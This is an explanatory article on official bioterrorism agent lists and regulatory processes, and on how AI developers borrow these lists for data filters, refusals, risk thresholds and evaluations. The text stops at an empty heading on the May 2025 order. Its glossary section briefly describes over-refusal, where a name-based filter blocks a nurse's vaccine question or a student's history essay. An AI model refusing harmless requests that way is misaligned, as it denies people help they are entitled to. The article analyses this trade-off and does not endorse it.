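# Bioterrorism agent lists and how they are used to define biological risk from AI

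## What the agent lists are and how AI developers use them

Governments and international bodies keep lists of the microorganisms and toxins that worry them most as possible weapons or causes of epidemics. Public health planners, laboratory inspectors, export officials and research funders all use such lists, and AI developers now use them too. Once language models could answer detailed questions about biology, developers needed a way to identify the areas of biology where an answer might help someone cause mass harm, and the lists were already public, official and easy to check. They are an imperfect fit because the bodies that wrote them had quite different purposes and did not have software in mind.

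### Agents, dual-use knowledge and research of concern

In this field, an *agent* is a microorganism or toxin that can cause disease or death in people, animals or plants. *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) reports that the World Health Organization reviewed 1,652 pathogens, while US security rules cover 63 agents and toxins. Any list is therefore highly selective, and which agents it includes depends on the question its selectors asked.

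*Dual-use knowledge* is knowledge that serves legitimate research and could also help someone cause harm. In arms control, "dual use" referred to civilian technology with military applications. The modern debate about dual-use biology owes much to the US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after the chair of the committee that wrote it. The committee, which worked after the anthrax letters of 2001, took "technology" to include know-how as well as products. It thought nobody could lock up dangerous pathogens and techniques the way states lock up fissile material, because the organisms occur in nature and the expertise had already spread around the world.

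The committee used several published experiments as test cases. In the best known, Australian researchers trying to control wild mice altered mousepox, a virus that poses no danger to people, and found that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Critics called the paper a blueprint for terrorists. The committee defended its publication, arguing that the techniques were already in the literature and that the result warned other scientists of something they needed to prepare for. After another paper described the chemical synthesis of poliovirus, members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution criticising the decision to publish it. The resolution failed, and many scientists thought the work was neither new nor threatening.

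In the mousepox case, the concern was about a finding more than an organism. The committee similarly proposed reviewing seven classes of experiment before they were carried out, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. It wanted scientists to do the reviews through the roughly 400 biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research. It preferred this to regulation because, according to the National Research Council, the judgements were qualitative and had to be made case by case. The committee conceded that none of these measures would stop a determined individual, and that rules confined to the United States would give little protection.

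US policy later narrowed the idea to *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), which is life-science research whose results someone could misapply to do serious harm with little or no modification. Texas Tech University's *Research Subject to Category 1 Oversight* adapts the US government's policy of May 2024 for the university's own researchers. The government's policy applied its DURC oversight, which it called Category 1, to research that met three conditions: it involved a listed agent, it could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine outcomes, and the institution or its funder judged it to be of concern. The third condition still required expert judgement, but a project had to involve a listed agent before it reached the experts.

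### A ban without a list

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the broadest prohibition in the field, does not list specific agents. It entered into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its first article covers biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. It also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", as quoted in *Biological weapons*, a page from a UN regional disarmament centre (UNRCPD). Lawyers call this the general purpose clause. Under it, a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing the same culture to make a weapon is illegal.

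Such a rule has the advantage of not going out of date. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, argues that the treaty already covers gene drives, automated laboratories and pathogens designed with AI because its prohibition depends on intent. A closed list would have to be amended to cover each of these.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot see a purpose. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary states, yet it ran the largest biological weapons complex ever built, much of it under civilian cover. The complex employed more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s. The National Research Council described the BWC as lacking effective verification and noted that the United States had rejected a draft protocol on compliance in 2001. The treaty also applies directly only to states, and it reaches individuals through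 the national laws that each member must pass.

References in the literature to a "Biological Weapons Convention list" can mislead readers, because the treaty has no binding list. *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) names such a list among the documents that US experts had consulted, but the citation leads to a 1999 procedural report by an ad hoc group of member states.

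### Why regulators need names

US federal law regulates the possession, use and transfer of certain agents and toxins, called *select agents*. The subset called *Tier 1* carries the strictest security rules. In 1995 US authorities arrested a microbiologist who had misrepresented his reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria, and the convictions that followed were for mail and wire fraud. A year later Congress ordered the government to draw up a list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us*. With a list, an inspector can check whether a vial holds a named organism and whether the laboratory has permission to keep it, without having to judge intent.

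Regulators rarely define an agent by name alone. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has footnotes that exempt particular strains and subtypes, and the programme can also exclude weakened strains. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, publishes the *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026). This list covers isolated live cultures, extracted toxins and deliberately contaminated material, but exempts vaccines. It applies to natural, modified and synthetic forms, and to certain genetic elements of the listed organisms. Each entry is thus a definition with exceptions, and someone who copies only the names into software, without the footnotes, ends up with a broader and cruder list than the one regulators use.

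The other two lists do not restrict anyone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorted potential bioterrorism agents into three priority groups, *Category A, B and C*, for public health preparedness. It ranked the groups by the damage an attack would do and did not estimate how likely an attack was. The WHO list of priority pathogens guides medical research, and a concept note describes its history and uses (WHO, 2022).

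| List | Who keeps it | Purpose | What follows when an agent is on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Categories A, B and C | CDC, which built the list on an expert meeting of June 1999 | To focus public health preparedness for bioterrorism | Planners improve surveillance and laboratory diagnosis and stockpile medicines, with most effort on Category A. Laboratories gain no new legal duty | Rotz and colleagues |
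| US select agents and toxins | CDC and the US Department of Agriculture, jointly | To control access to agents that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health | Facilities must register and accept inspection, staff must undergo an FBI risk assessment, and violations can bring civil or criminal penalties | Federal Select Agent Program |
| Australia Group control lists | The member governments, by common decision | To keep exports from feeding biological weapons programmes | Member governments apply national export controls to the agent | Australia Group |
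| WHO priority pathogens | WHO, through its R&D Blueprint | To speed research on epidemic threats that lack adequate medical countermeasures | Researchers get roadmaps, target profiles for new products and trial designs. The list restricts nobody | WHO |

The lists in the table share many agents but are not interchangeable. The select agent list includes six plant pathogens and more than a dozen animal disease agents. Its Tier 1 includes the viruses that cause smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, because the criteria for that tier include devastating effects on the economy as well as mass casualties. In this respect, "select agents" is too broad a category for a developer concerned with human deaths. The CDC categories rank threats to people, so a developer concerned with food supplies would find them too narrow.

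The Australia Group compiles its export control list by considering what a weapons programme might try to buy. Yang, in *Australia Group Adds 14 Pathogens to Control List*, described the aim as preventing the export of items that could be used to produce biological weapons. According to the Federal Register (2023), the group also reviews its lists partly to harmonise its members' controls, so that exporters in different countries face much the same rules. One of the bacteria on the group's short warning list is, by the group's account, ubiquitous in nature, and is listed because past weapons programmes acquired it.

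### What the WHO list is for

The WHO list is the easiest of the four to misread as a ranking of danger. WHO explains in *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* that there are many potential pathogens and limited money for research, so it selects diseases that could cause epidemics and for which there are insufficient or no medical countermeasures. Member states asked for a plan to do this in May 2015, and the first list followed that December.

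*World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the review of January 2017. A committee of 24 experts considered 18 diseases and scored the ten that were not already on the 2015 list from 0 to 1,000. A score of 1,000 meant a perfect fit with the programme, and 0 meant that the disease had no epidemic potential, that effective countermeasures were already on the market, or both. Under that rule, a dangerous disease with a good vaccine should score near the bottom. A security analyst could learn almost nothing from that score about the harm the agent could do in an attack, because the score would reflect the available vaccine.

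The authors acknowledged that the exercise was rough. Removing the countermeasures criterion from the ranking model barely changed the order of the diseases, which is odd because the list is meant to identify diseases that lack countermeasures. They also observed that the diseases with the strongest support had all caused recent major outbreaks, a sign of recall bias. PreventionWeb's *Top epidemic-prone diseases without sufficient counter measures* cautions that the list is not exhaustive and does not indicate the most likely causes of the next epidemic.

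In 2024 WHO changed how it prioritises pathogens. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 viral families and one group of bacteria, and the WHO report recommended research on whole families instead of a few well-known pathogens. It compared the old approach to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is good there. The report also kept "Pathogen X", a placeholder for an unknown cause of a future epidemic. As of June 2026, WHO's web page on priority diseases still showed the older, shorter list. A developer who writes "WHO priority pathogens" into a policy has to specify the edition, because the 2017 list has about ten entries and the 2024 table runs to several pages.

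### Language models, biological models and the vocabulary of AI risk

AI developers apply the lists to both general language models and *biological AI models*. General language models learn mainly from text and answer in text, while biological models learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and typically return a sequence, a predicted structure or a score. The lists consist of names, which makes them easier to apply to language models. A person who asks a language model about ricin will usually type the word "ricin", which simple software can spot. A biological model works on strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or protein, and these don't have to include an organism's name. Someone must therefore translate a list into *sequences of concern*, which are genetic sequences that a DNA or RNA supplier should flag because of the organism or function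 they are tied to, before it can be used with a biological model.

The scope of biological risk can be defined by the organism named (*agent-based*), the activity requested (*task-based*) or what a sequence does (*function-based*). The select agent list is agent-based. The seven classes of experiment from 2004 are close to task-based, since they are defined by what the work would achieve. A separate distinction is between *known threats*, which are agents that experts already recognise as dangerous, and *novel threats*, which are agents that do not yet exist or have no precedent. A list of names can include only known threats. The BWC avoids this limitation by banning a purpose instead of listing agents.

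*Uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with other available tools. Researchers usually compare groups, since one person cannot attempt a task afresh twice. If, in a hypothetical study, 20 of 100 novices complete a task with a search engine and 30 of another 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. These two figures can give very different impressions. Uplift also depends on the baseline, so a model that only repeats what a search engine finds in a minute gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

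A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer says in advance what it will do if testing shows that a model has reached that level, such as restricting access or tightening security. The commitment is only as clear as the description of the ability, and developers often describe it by referring to a class of weapon or agent.

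Safeguards can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a filter that blocks every mention of anthrax or smallpox will block a nurse's question about side effects of the anthrax vaccine and a student's request for help with an essay on the history of smallpox.

### Where the lists enter AI development

Four uses of the lists matter here, each at a different point in a model's life. The earliest is the *training-data filter*, in which a developer removes documents or sequences related to listed agents before training, in the hope that the model never learns the dangerous information. Agent names are convenient for filtering because a computer can search an enormous body of text for them with little computation. But a filter based on names would also remove much of the literature on how to detect, treat and prevent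 the diseases, because those papers mention the agents too.

*Refusals* come later, when someone is using the model. The developer must decide which questions the model should decline, and an agent list is a convenient starting point. This use is also the furthest from the lists' original purposes. Registration rules and export controls mainly govern cultures, toxins and shipments, and the CDC and WHO lists are used to direct funding. None of the four was made to decide whether a person may read an explanation. The scientists who considered the problem of information in 2004 concluded that it needed expert judgement, case by case. Experts cannot review every message to a chatbot, so developers need a rule instead, and one based on agent names is the simplest to write.

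Developers also use the lists to word the thresholds in their safety policies, which have to state which biological harms would trigger stronger safeguards. A policy can do this briefly by citing an official category. Whether that is enough depends on which list and edition the policy cites, and on whether the developer meant the listed agents as the full extent of the danger or as examples of it.

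The last use is *evaluation scope*, the choice of agents and tasks on which testers examine a model. Testers cannot cover everything, and a list gives them a defensible place to start. However, results on a few listed agents are evidence about those agents, and a developer who wants to make a claim about biological risk in general needs some further reason to think the model would do as well or as badly on others.

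## How the CDC sorted agents into Categories A, B and C

The CDC categories began as a way to decide how to spend money. For fiscal year 1999, Congress gave the CDC $51 million to start a national stockpile of medicines and vaccines for civilians, and the agency also led planning for the public health response to bioterrorism. It could not buy drugs, develop laboratory tests and train doctors for every microbe that makes people ill, so it needed a short list of agents to start with.

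The CDC's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), already had a list, which government auditors criticized. *Combating Terrorism* (Hinton, 1999) gave the Senate preliminary findings from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. An HHS group had planned the medical stockpile around four agents, those that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and tularemia (a bacterial disease). Officials said they had chosen the agents by "evolutionary consensus" among health experts, but they had kept no record of the process. Several planned purchases were aimed at the worst possible outcome and did not match what intelligence agencies thought terrorists were likely to use.

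### The meeting of June 1999

On 3 and 4 June 1999, less than three months after that testimony, a broader group met to review the threats. It included infectious disease specialists, public health officials, law enforcement officials, and civilian and military intelligence experts. Rotz and colleagues, all CDC staff, describe the meeting and what followed. The CDC wanted a method that others could review and repeat.

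The group started from five unclassified lists: the US select agent list, the Australia Group's export control list, a military list of biological warfare agents, the misleadingly named "Biological Weapons Convention list", and a list from a 1970 WHO report. Participants with security clearance also read classified intelligence on suspected threats. Starting from these sources favoured agents that earlier bodies had already named. Because later lists are partly based on earlier ones, an agent's presence on several official lists does not represent several independent judgements that it is dangerous.

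Rotz and colleagues concluded that civilian planners could not simply adopt a military list of agents. Military planners had chosen agents with troops in mind, whereas a civilian population has a wider range of ages and health conditions and may be more vulnerable to contaminated food. In 1984, for example, someone deliberately contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella*. The same caution about adopting a list made for another purpose applies to AI developers who use the civilian one.

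The experts judged agents in four areas:

- **Public health impact:** how much illness and death the agent would cause.
- **Delivery potential:** whether an attacker could produce it in quantity and expose many people, and whether it would then spread from person to person.
- **Public perception:** how much fear and civil disruption it might provoke.
- **Special preparedness needs:** what stockpiles, surveillance or diagnostic tests the health system would have to add.

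The last two make sense in a preparedness plan, though they would be odd in a measure of how deadly an agent is. Frightened people go to hospital whether or not they are infected. In *Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, a summary of the CDC's strategic plan, Khan, Levitt and Sage (2000) expected the "worried well" to add to the demand for supplies, diagnostic tests and hospital beds.

The experts at the meeting made the first selection subjectively, discussing the agents and picking those they felt could have a high impact. CDC staff looked for objective indicators in each area only after the meeting, then used them to rate the agents. The published table covers sixteen diseases, all in Categories A and B, and gives no ratings for agents that the experts had passed over. It can therefore show how the chosen agents differ from one another, but not whether they would have been chosen if the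 same scoring had been applied to a wider field.

### How the ratings work

The paper's appendix, *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents* (2002), explains that CDC staff scored each disease by giving it zero to three plus signs in each of six columns.

| Column | What CDC staff considered | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Whether patients would need hospital care | ++ if most likely, + if many could be outpatients |
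| Death | Expected mortality without treatment | +++ for 50% or more, ++ for 21–49%, + for 20% or less |
| Production and dissemination | Availability, laboratory containment required, main route of infection, stability in the environment | Four sub-scores added up, with the total converted to +, ++ or +++ |
| Person-to-person spread | Whether the disease passes through the air, by contact or both | 0 for little or no risk, up to +++ for both routes |
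| Public perception | Headlines over one year | 0 for fewer than 5, + for 5–20, ++ for 21–45, +++ for more than 45 |
| Special preparation | Need for stockpiled medicines, for better surveillance and education, and for faster laboratory diagnosis | One + for each need |

The CDC assigned the final category from an "overall evaluation" of these ratings, and the paper gives no formula for it. Adding up the plus signs happens to produce the same categories, since every Category A disease has at least ten and every Category B disease has nine or fewer. Without the last two columns, though, the totals no longer separate the two categories. Smallpox and botulism, which are in Category A, then have seven plus signs each, and so does glanders, a Category B bacterial disease best known in horses. Tularemia, in Category A, and ricin poisoning, in Category B, have six each.

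The ratings for four of these diseases show where the difference arises.

| Disease | Illness | Death | Production and dissemination | Person-to-person spread | Public perception | Special preparation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tularemia | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | + | +++ | A |
| Ricin poisoning | ++ | ++ | ++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | B |
| Botulism | ++ | +++ | ++ | 0 | ++ | +++ | A |
| Glanders | ++ | +++ | ++ | 0 | 0 | ++ | B |

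### Why tularemia is in A and ricin is in B

Tularemia and ricin have identical ratings for illness, death, dissemination and person-to-person spread. Their ratings for public perception and special preparation each differ by one plus sign.

To rate public perception, CDC staff searched a database of about 233 newspapers and 70 radio or television sources for the year to 1 June 1999. They counted titles that contained the name of the agent or disease, or a general term such as "bioterrorism". Tularemia received one plus, for 5 to 20 titles, and ricin received a zero, for fewer than 5, so their counts could have differed by only one title.

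Counting headlines is a crude but understandable way to measure how the public might react to an attack. It has little to do with how dangerous an agent is. Cholera received the same +++ as smallpox and anthrax, although its ratings for illness and death were the lowest available. A headline did not have to mention terrorism to be counted, so news of an ordinary cholera outbreak would have qualified. The count also ended more than two years before the anthrax letters of 2001.

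The other plus sign reflects preparation that the health system still had to do. Tularemia needed all three kinds of special preparation and ricin needed two. Rotz and colleagues don't say which kind ricin didn't need, but they say Category B agents generally add little to the list of medicines to stockpile. HHS had decided to stockpile for tularemia before the experts met.

This column can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of danger. An agent with no useful drug may lose a plus sign because there is nothing to stockpile, even though the lack of a drug would worry a security analyst more. The European Union's method instead subtracts available treatment from the threat score, so an agent with no treatment keeps its full score. *Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) gives the formula as T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C, where T is the threat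 level, B a base score, M mortality, A the ability to spread as an aerosol, D spread between people, Tr the drugs and vaccines available, and C production potential.

Tian and Zheng found that the EU and Russia both put the bacterium that causes glanders in their highest group, while the CDC put it in its second. The CDC gave it the same ratings for illness, death and delivery as botulism. The three lists agreed on most agents, partly because the EU's base score refers to the CDC list, so the disagreements are more informative.

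Twelve of the sixteen diseases received the same ++ for production and dissemination, so that column does little to distinguish them. Agents that needed stricter laboratory containment scored lower because the CDC thought producing them would take more technical skill and better facilities. AI developers assess whether a language model could supply some of that skill. If it could, a low rating from 1999 might overstate how hard the agent would be to produce.

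### Why engineered agents were left out

The experts considered genetically engineered agents but did not rank them. Rotz and colleagues explain that nobody could predict the nature of such agents, so specific preparations could not be identified. Leaving them unranked was sensible for planning a stockpile and laboratory testing, which requires knowing which vaccines or drugs to order and what the tests should detect.

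The CDC did not assume that agents left off the critical list posed little threat. Khan and colleagues warned in 2000 that terrorists might use new agents or unlisted organisms, including engineered ones. They proposed improving general surveillance and laboratory capacity, which would help in any unusual outbreak, whatever its cause. Someone who uses Category A for another purpose gets only the list, without these measures to cover the agents missing from it.

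Rotz and colleagues define Category C as agents that did not seem to pose a high bioterrorism risk at the time but could emerge as threats as scientific understanding improved. The CDC's public web page, *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases*, instead defines it as emerging pathogens that "could be engineered for mass dissemination in the future". The page's examples, Nipah virus and hantavirus, are natural, although this definition can easily give the impression that the CDC included engineered agents. An earlier version also named yellow fever and multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, according to *Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, a summary of the strategic plan for clinicians. Category C is therefore closer to a watch list than to the lowest of three levels of severity, since the web page describes its agents as potentially causing high rates of illness and death.

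### Why likelihood was left out

According to Rotz and colleagues, the CDC left out likelihood because no information was available on which agents attackers were more likely to use. GAO's September 1999 report *Combating Terrorism* seems to conflict with this. It says that intelligence agencies had already issued judgements on which agents foreign terrorists would most likely use, although the FBI had produced no formal written assessment for domestic terrorists. The two accounts may still be compatible. Hinton had conceded that reporting on foreign threats was often general and hard to use without clarification, so such judgements might not have let the experts compare sixteen diseases.

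Leaving out the likelihood of an attack can change how agents rank. In a made-up example, agent X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being used in a given year and would kill 100,000 people, while agent Y has a 1 in 50 chance and would kill 10,000. X ranks first by the damage from an attack, but Y is expected to cause more deaths per year on average (200 versus 100).

Rotz and colleagues accepted that small attacks might be more likely than large ones, and that attacks with conventional weapons were more likely than either, but they argued that health agencies had to prepare for a catastrophic one. Hinton argued that a government that spends its money on worst cases may miss the threats it is more likely to face. Both positions are reasonable for a health agency, and the choice depends on how much the agency fears being unprepared for a rare disaster.

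Later readers have often missed the distinction. *Bioterrorism*, an article for plastic surgeons, describes the CDC categories as "based on likelihood of use and risk factors", which is close to the opposite of what the CDC did. The Hawaii Department of Health's *Bioterrorism-Related* page says that "Category A agents are most dangerous". This is more accurate, since Category A contains the agents that the CDC expected to do the most damage to public health, but the page doesn't mention that publicity and stockpile needs also influenced the categories.

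The CDC's web page encouraged such readings by giving short definitions without the ratings. It describes Category B agents as having low mortality rates, but the list below that definition includes glanders, which had the highest rating for death, and ricin, which had the middle one. These ambiguities remain when the label is used for another purpose, as when OpenAI used the term "CDC Class A" in its risk thresholds.

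### Categories that were meant to change

Rotz and colleagues say that nobody should treat the categories as definitive. They expected agents to move as new information arrived, and ratings to fall as the health system filled its gaps. Smallpox, for example, would score lower for special preparation, and therefore lower overall, once the country had enough vaccine and better diagnostic tests. An agent that had seemed unimportant might also need to be added to the list, because a population gradually loses its immunity after a disease has been eliminated.

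A priority list for a stockpile should change in this way, because money should go to other needs once one has been met. But this makes the categories unreliable as a permanent ranking of agents. The smallpox virus would be just as harmful to an unvaccinated person after the CDC had filled its stockpile as before. The CDC's public page still listed smallpox in Category A in 2009, but it didn't show the ratings, so readers could not tell whether anyone had repeated the scoring.

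The categories still work well in the setting they were made for. *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019* (Broertjes, Franz and colleagues, 2023) used the top CDC and European groups to decide which diseases to count. Knowing how often these diseases occur naturally helps a health service recognise an unusual cluster. Research funding has moved away from the categories. In 2017 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases still sorted its priority pathogens into Categories A, B and C, but by July 2026 its published list was arranged by type of organism, with no priority groups.

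European planners linked lists to their purposes even more closely. *The European Commission’s Task Force on Bioterrorism* describes a matrix that scored each agent's public health impact and could also show where the response to it needed strengthening. The agents that deserved most attention varied with the type of action, so the task force produced separate lists for different areas of preparedness.

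## How agents enter and leave the legal lists

The CDC's preparedness categories imposed no duties on anyone, so the agency could revise them whenever it saw a reason to. The select agent list, by contrast, is part of federal regulations, and people who break those regulations can face prosecution. Officials normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments and answer them before changing the list. This gives laboratories warning but takes a long time.

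### From transfers to possession

In the 1995 plague case, prosecutors relied on fraud charges because no US statute stopped a private citizen from buying or owning the bacteria. In the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, Congress told HHS to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The resulting rules covered shipments between facilities, so a laboratory that already held a listed agent and never sent it anywhere did not have to register.

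Congress closed that gap after the anthrax letters. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended control to possession and use, and companion legislation gave the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) its own list for threats to animals and plants. Both departments regulate the "overlap" agents, which threaten people as well as livestock. If only one department removes an overlap agent, laboratories remain subject to the other's rules, so the two try to coordinate removals.

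Many laboratories struggled to meet the new requirements in time. The Scientist reported that in late 2003 the government offered provisional certificates to scientists who had filed their paperwork before a November deadline but whose FBI background checks were unfinished.

### The listing criteria and what listing requires

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of HHS to consider four criteria when deciding whether to list an agent: the effect of exposure on human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, whether effective drugs and vaccines exist, and any other criteria the Secretary thinks appropriate, including the needs of children. The Secretary must also consult other departments and scientific experts. In its December 2024 final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the CDC expands the four criteria into fifteen factors, such as the case fatality rate, stability in air,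 ease of production and the burden on hospitals, but does not weight them or set a score that an agent must reach.

Unlike the criteria behind Categories A, B and C, these criteria do not include newspaper headlines. Under the statute, an effective medicine is also a reason to leave an agent off the list, whereas in the preparedness ratings an agent could gain a plus sign because there was a medicine to stockpile.

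A facility that wants to keep a listed agent must register, undergo inspections and have its staff checked by the FBI. It must also name a Responsible Official, keep its registration up to date and get approval before transferring the agent. The CDC put the one-time cost of registering to work with one group of bacteria at about $29,000. Diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a sample are exempt if they secure, report and destroy it; without this exemption, a hospital could break the law by testing a sick patient.

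### Tier 1 and the revision of 2012

In July 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13546 directed the departments to designate as Tier 1 the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Risk of misuse is not among the criteria listed in the 2002 statute. The departments named the first Tier 1 agents in October 2012. Facilities that hold them need stronger security, an occupational health programme for laboratory staff and ongoing checks on whether people with access are suitable.

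The order also asked the departments to consider shortening the list, and the 2012 revision removed several agents and toxins and narrowed other entries. That year the CDC also excluded one of the two main variants of monkeypox virus, because it did not consider that variant a severe threat to public health. In January 2024, the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed naming only the other variant on the list. The agency abandoned the idea, partly because laboratory tests could not always tell the variants apart. A sample of monkeypox virus therefore counts as a select agent until someone shows that it belongs to the excluded variant.

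In the same review, the CDC kept the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin in Tier 1 for practical reasons, although it agreed that they did not meet the standard for that tier. It had proposed moving the bacteria out of Tier 1 while leaving the toxin in, and nine of the fourteen comments supported the move. But one commenter pointed out that a single experiment can involve both the bacteria and the toxin, so the CDC would have to explain in detail which rules applied at each step. The CDC also expected trouble checking compliance. The bacteria are still marked as Tier 1 in the Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025).

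The CDC moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1 because it spreads between people, kills an estimated 40% to 100% of those with the disease and can cause lasting neurological damage. Nine of the ten comments were against the change, most of them on the grounds that the CDC's reasons applied equally to other highly dangerous agents that were on the list but outside Tier 1. The CDC disagreed, and noted that the change would cost almost nothing because all eight facilities registered for Nipah already followed Tier 1 rules for other agents.

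The CDC's preparedness page gives Nipah virus as an example of Category C, which resembles a watch list, but the agency also places the virus in Tier 1, its strictest security tier. The two labels are compatible because the tiers concern laboratory security and the categories concern public health planning. But an AI developer who refers to "Category A" would treat Nipah differently from one who refers to "Tier 1", perhaps without either having considered the difference.

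### A two-yearly review that took almost five years

The statute requires HHS to review and republish its list at least every two years. The latest completed review took much longer.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2020 | The CDC asks for comments on possible changes | |
| 11 December 2020 | A committee of federal experts holds the last of seven meetings on the comments | 9 months |
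| 30 January 2024 | The CDC publishes its proposed changes | Over 3 years |
| 1 April 2024 | The second comment period closes | 2 months |
| 17 December 2024 | The CDC publishes the final rule | 8 months |
| 16 January 2025 | The changes take effect | 1 month |

The most important change, and the least controversial, was the removal of three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill. Of the 335 comments in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two opposed it. In 2024 the CDC received 37 comments in favour of removal and none against. The CDC agreed that the disease rarely kills or passes between people and can be treated with antibiotics. As evidence that *Brucella* was an unlikely weapon, it cited what it called recent literature, which described the bacteria's place among bioterrorism agents as "mainly of historical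 significance". The paper it quoted was published in 2006, almost nineteen years before the removal took effect.

The CDC does not explain the gap of more than three years between the committee's last meeting and the proposal. The COVID-19 pandemic, which occupied the agency for much of that time, probably accounts for some of it. Scientific disagreement seems an unlikely cause, because few people objected. White House review was not the main obstacle either, since the budget office received the final rule on 3 October 2024 and approved it about two months later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CDC Final Rule on Select Agents and Toxins Update* (2024).

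USDA removed the same three species and two other agents that it alone regulated. These five removals brought the combined list down to 63, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. USDA explains in its companion rule, in the same issue of the Federal Register (2024), that it began the review within two years of completing the previous one. If the two years run from the end of one review to the start of the next, a review could take five years and still meet the requirement, and a change could wait seven years. The next review would then not have to begin until about the end of 2026.

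### The faster route for SARS hybrids

The CDC can add an agent quickly when it thinks the matter is urgent. On 17 November 2021, it issued an interim rule, effective immediately, that listed laboratory-made hybrids of the virus that causes COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2) and the earlier SARS virus. It published the final rule on 3 March 2023. Laboratories had to follow the new requirements for more than fifteen months before the CDC finished the usual process.

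The CDC did not list SARS-CoV-2 itself. Restricting which laboratories may hold a virus can achieve little when millions of people are already infected with it. The entry for the hybrids covers only viruses deliberately altered in a particular way, which shows that a list can include engineered agents. The CDC's experts had left such agents unranked in 1999 because they could not predict what they would be like. In 2021 the agency could describe the modification that worried it, so it could write an entry.

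Delays in the ordinary process affected removals more than urgent additions. An agent may still be on the list years after most specialists have stopped regarding it as a severe threat, so its presence is weak evidence of what regulators currently think. An agent's absence is also hard to interpret, because regulators may have judged it harmless, decided that laboratory security would not help, or not yet considered it. This evidence comes mostly from one review, much of which took place during a pandemic, so other reviews may not take as long.

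### How the Australia Group decides

The Australia Group changes its export control lists by consensus among more than forty governments, so any one of them can block an addition or a removal. No statute sets criteria or a deadline for these decisions. Unlike US regulators, the group does not have to publish drafts and answer public comments, so outsiders learn less about why an agent is on the list.

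A decision by the group binds exporters only once their government writes it into its own export rules, so the same agent can come under control in one country months before it does in another. The group accepts these inconveniences because its purpose is to keep its members' controls alike. If one country did not control an agent that the others did, a weapons programme could buy it there.

The different procedures affect what an entry means. An agent added to the select agent list is one that one or two US departments found to be a severe threat under criteria set by Congress. The Australia Group adds an agent when every member is willing to control its export, and that willingness can depend on diplomatic and commercial considerations as well as on how dangerous the agent is.

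### Combining agents with experimental outcomes

The select agent rules mainly control who may hold an agent and how securely they must keep it. The US government used separate policies to oversee what federally funded researchers did with the most worrying agents. Its first policy on dual-use research of concern, issued in March 2012, required funding agencies to review their projects. A second policy, issued in September 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research.

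Both policies required review only for projects that involved one of fifteen listed agents or toxins and one of seven listed experimental outcomes, such as making a vaccine less effective. This limited the number of experiments reviewers had to examine, and routine work on a listed agent did not automatically count as research of concern. But work on an unlisted organism did not require review, even if its outcome was worrying. The Australian mousepox experiment, which did much to start the debate, would have fallen outside both policies because mousepox was not among the fifteen agents.

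The May 2024 policy greatly expanded the range of agents covered. Its Category 1 included all select agents, all Risk Group 4 agents and some Risk Group 3 agents. It also included some agents without a risk group if federal guidance recommended handling them at biosafety level 3 or 4. Risk groups classify agents by how seriously they affect healthy adults and whether treatment is available, with Group 4 the most serious. Biosafety levels describe the precautions a laboratory should take, and level 4 is the strictest. The policy also increased the number of outcomes from seven to nine.

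Officials designed the risk groups and biosafety levels to prevent laboratory accidents, and the 2024 policy used them to identify research that someone could misuse. The two purposes overlap, because an agent that could kill a laboratory worker could often harm other people too. But a biosafety level also reflects the risk that a particular procedure will infect the person doing it, which has little to do with whether the results could help an attacker.

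The 2024 policy also added a second category, for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The government had previously overseen that research under separate guidance from 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reviewers identified these pathogens by their expected capabilities, so a pathogen did not have to be on a list to fall into this category.

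### The order of May 2025 and its replacement policy

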